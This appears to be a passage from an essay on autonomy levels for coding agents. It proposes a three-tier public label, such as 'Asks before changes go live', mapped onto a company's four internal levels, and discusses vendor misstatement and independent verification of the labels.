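In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that people don't need to review code at all. He claims that agents can achieve every goal of code review at lower cost, and that making people review everything agents write gives no meaningful assurance. Chung and Hassan didn't measure how many defects appeared after each kind of review, so their data can't show whether he is right. Most of their data also come from mid-2025, and practice may have changed since then.

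If Monperrus is right, the company should rewrite the last column of its final table but can keep the levels. It would therefore be sensible to put the level definitions and the review rules in separate documents, much as SAE International leaves details to other standards.

### The same agents with a public label

Now suppose a trade association wants to label these agents for the public. A typical buyer might be a shop owner who wants an agent to maintain a website and has never heard of merging code. The association could use three phrases instead of four numbers:

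| Public label | Company levels it covers |
|---|---|
| Asks before every edit | 1 |
| Asks before changes go live | 2 and 3 |
| Can make live changes without asking | 4 |

The company separates Levels 2 and 3 because different people do the reviews. A shop owner only needs to know whether the website could change without permission, so the public label can merge the two levels.

The association also decides to label products rather than particular combinations of settings and tasks, because buyers choose products. The editing agent appears twice in the company's sample, with automatic approval off and on, so the twelve agents are only eleven products. The association rates each product by the most independent setting a buyer can turn on, because too weak a warning could leave a buyer with a broken website, while too strong a warning may waste some time. If the other ten products have only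 one setting each, two products get the first label, seven get the second and two get the third.

Foolproofness matters much more for this label. Inside the company, an engineer can look up an agent's settings, and a team that misstates them has to answer to colleagues. A vendor might exaggerate a product's independence to make it seem advanced, or understate it to make it seem safe, and few shop owners could tell. The association would need someone with no ties to the vendor to check the settings. It should also ask ordinary buyers what they think "go live" means before printing the label.

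SAE International publishes a simplified version of its driving levels for the public. The association could likewise publish its three labels for the public and the company's four levels for engineers. Each level falls under only one label, so engineers could convert a company rating into a public one, provided both ratings cover the same settings.

The company could revise its levels in an afternoon, but changing a public label might take years, as it did with the energy label. However, the association has less reason than the EU to leave an empty class at the top, because appliances can keep becoming more efficient, while an agent that already makes live changes without asking can't become more autonomous in that respect.
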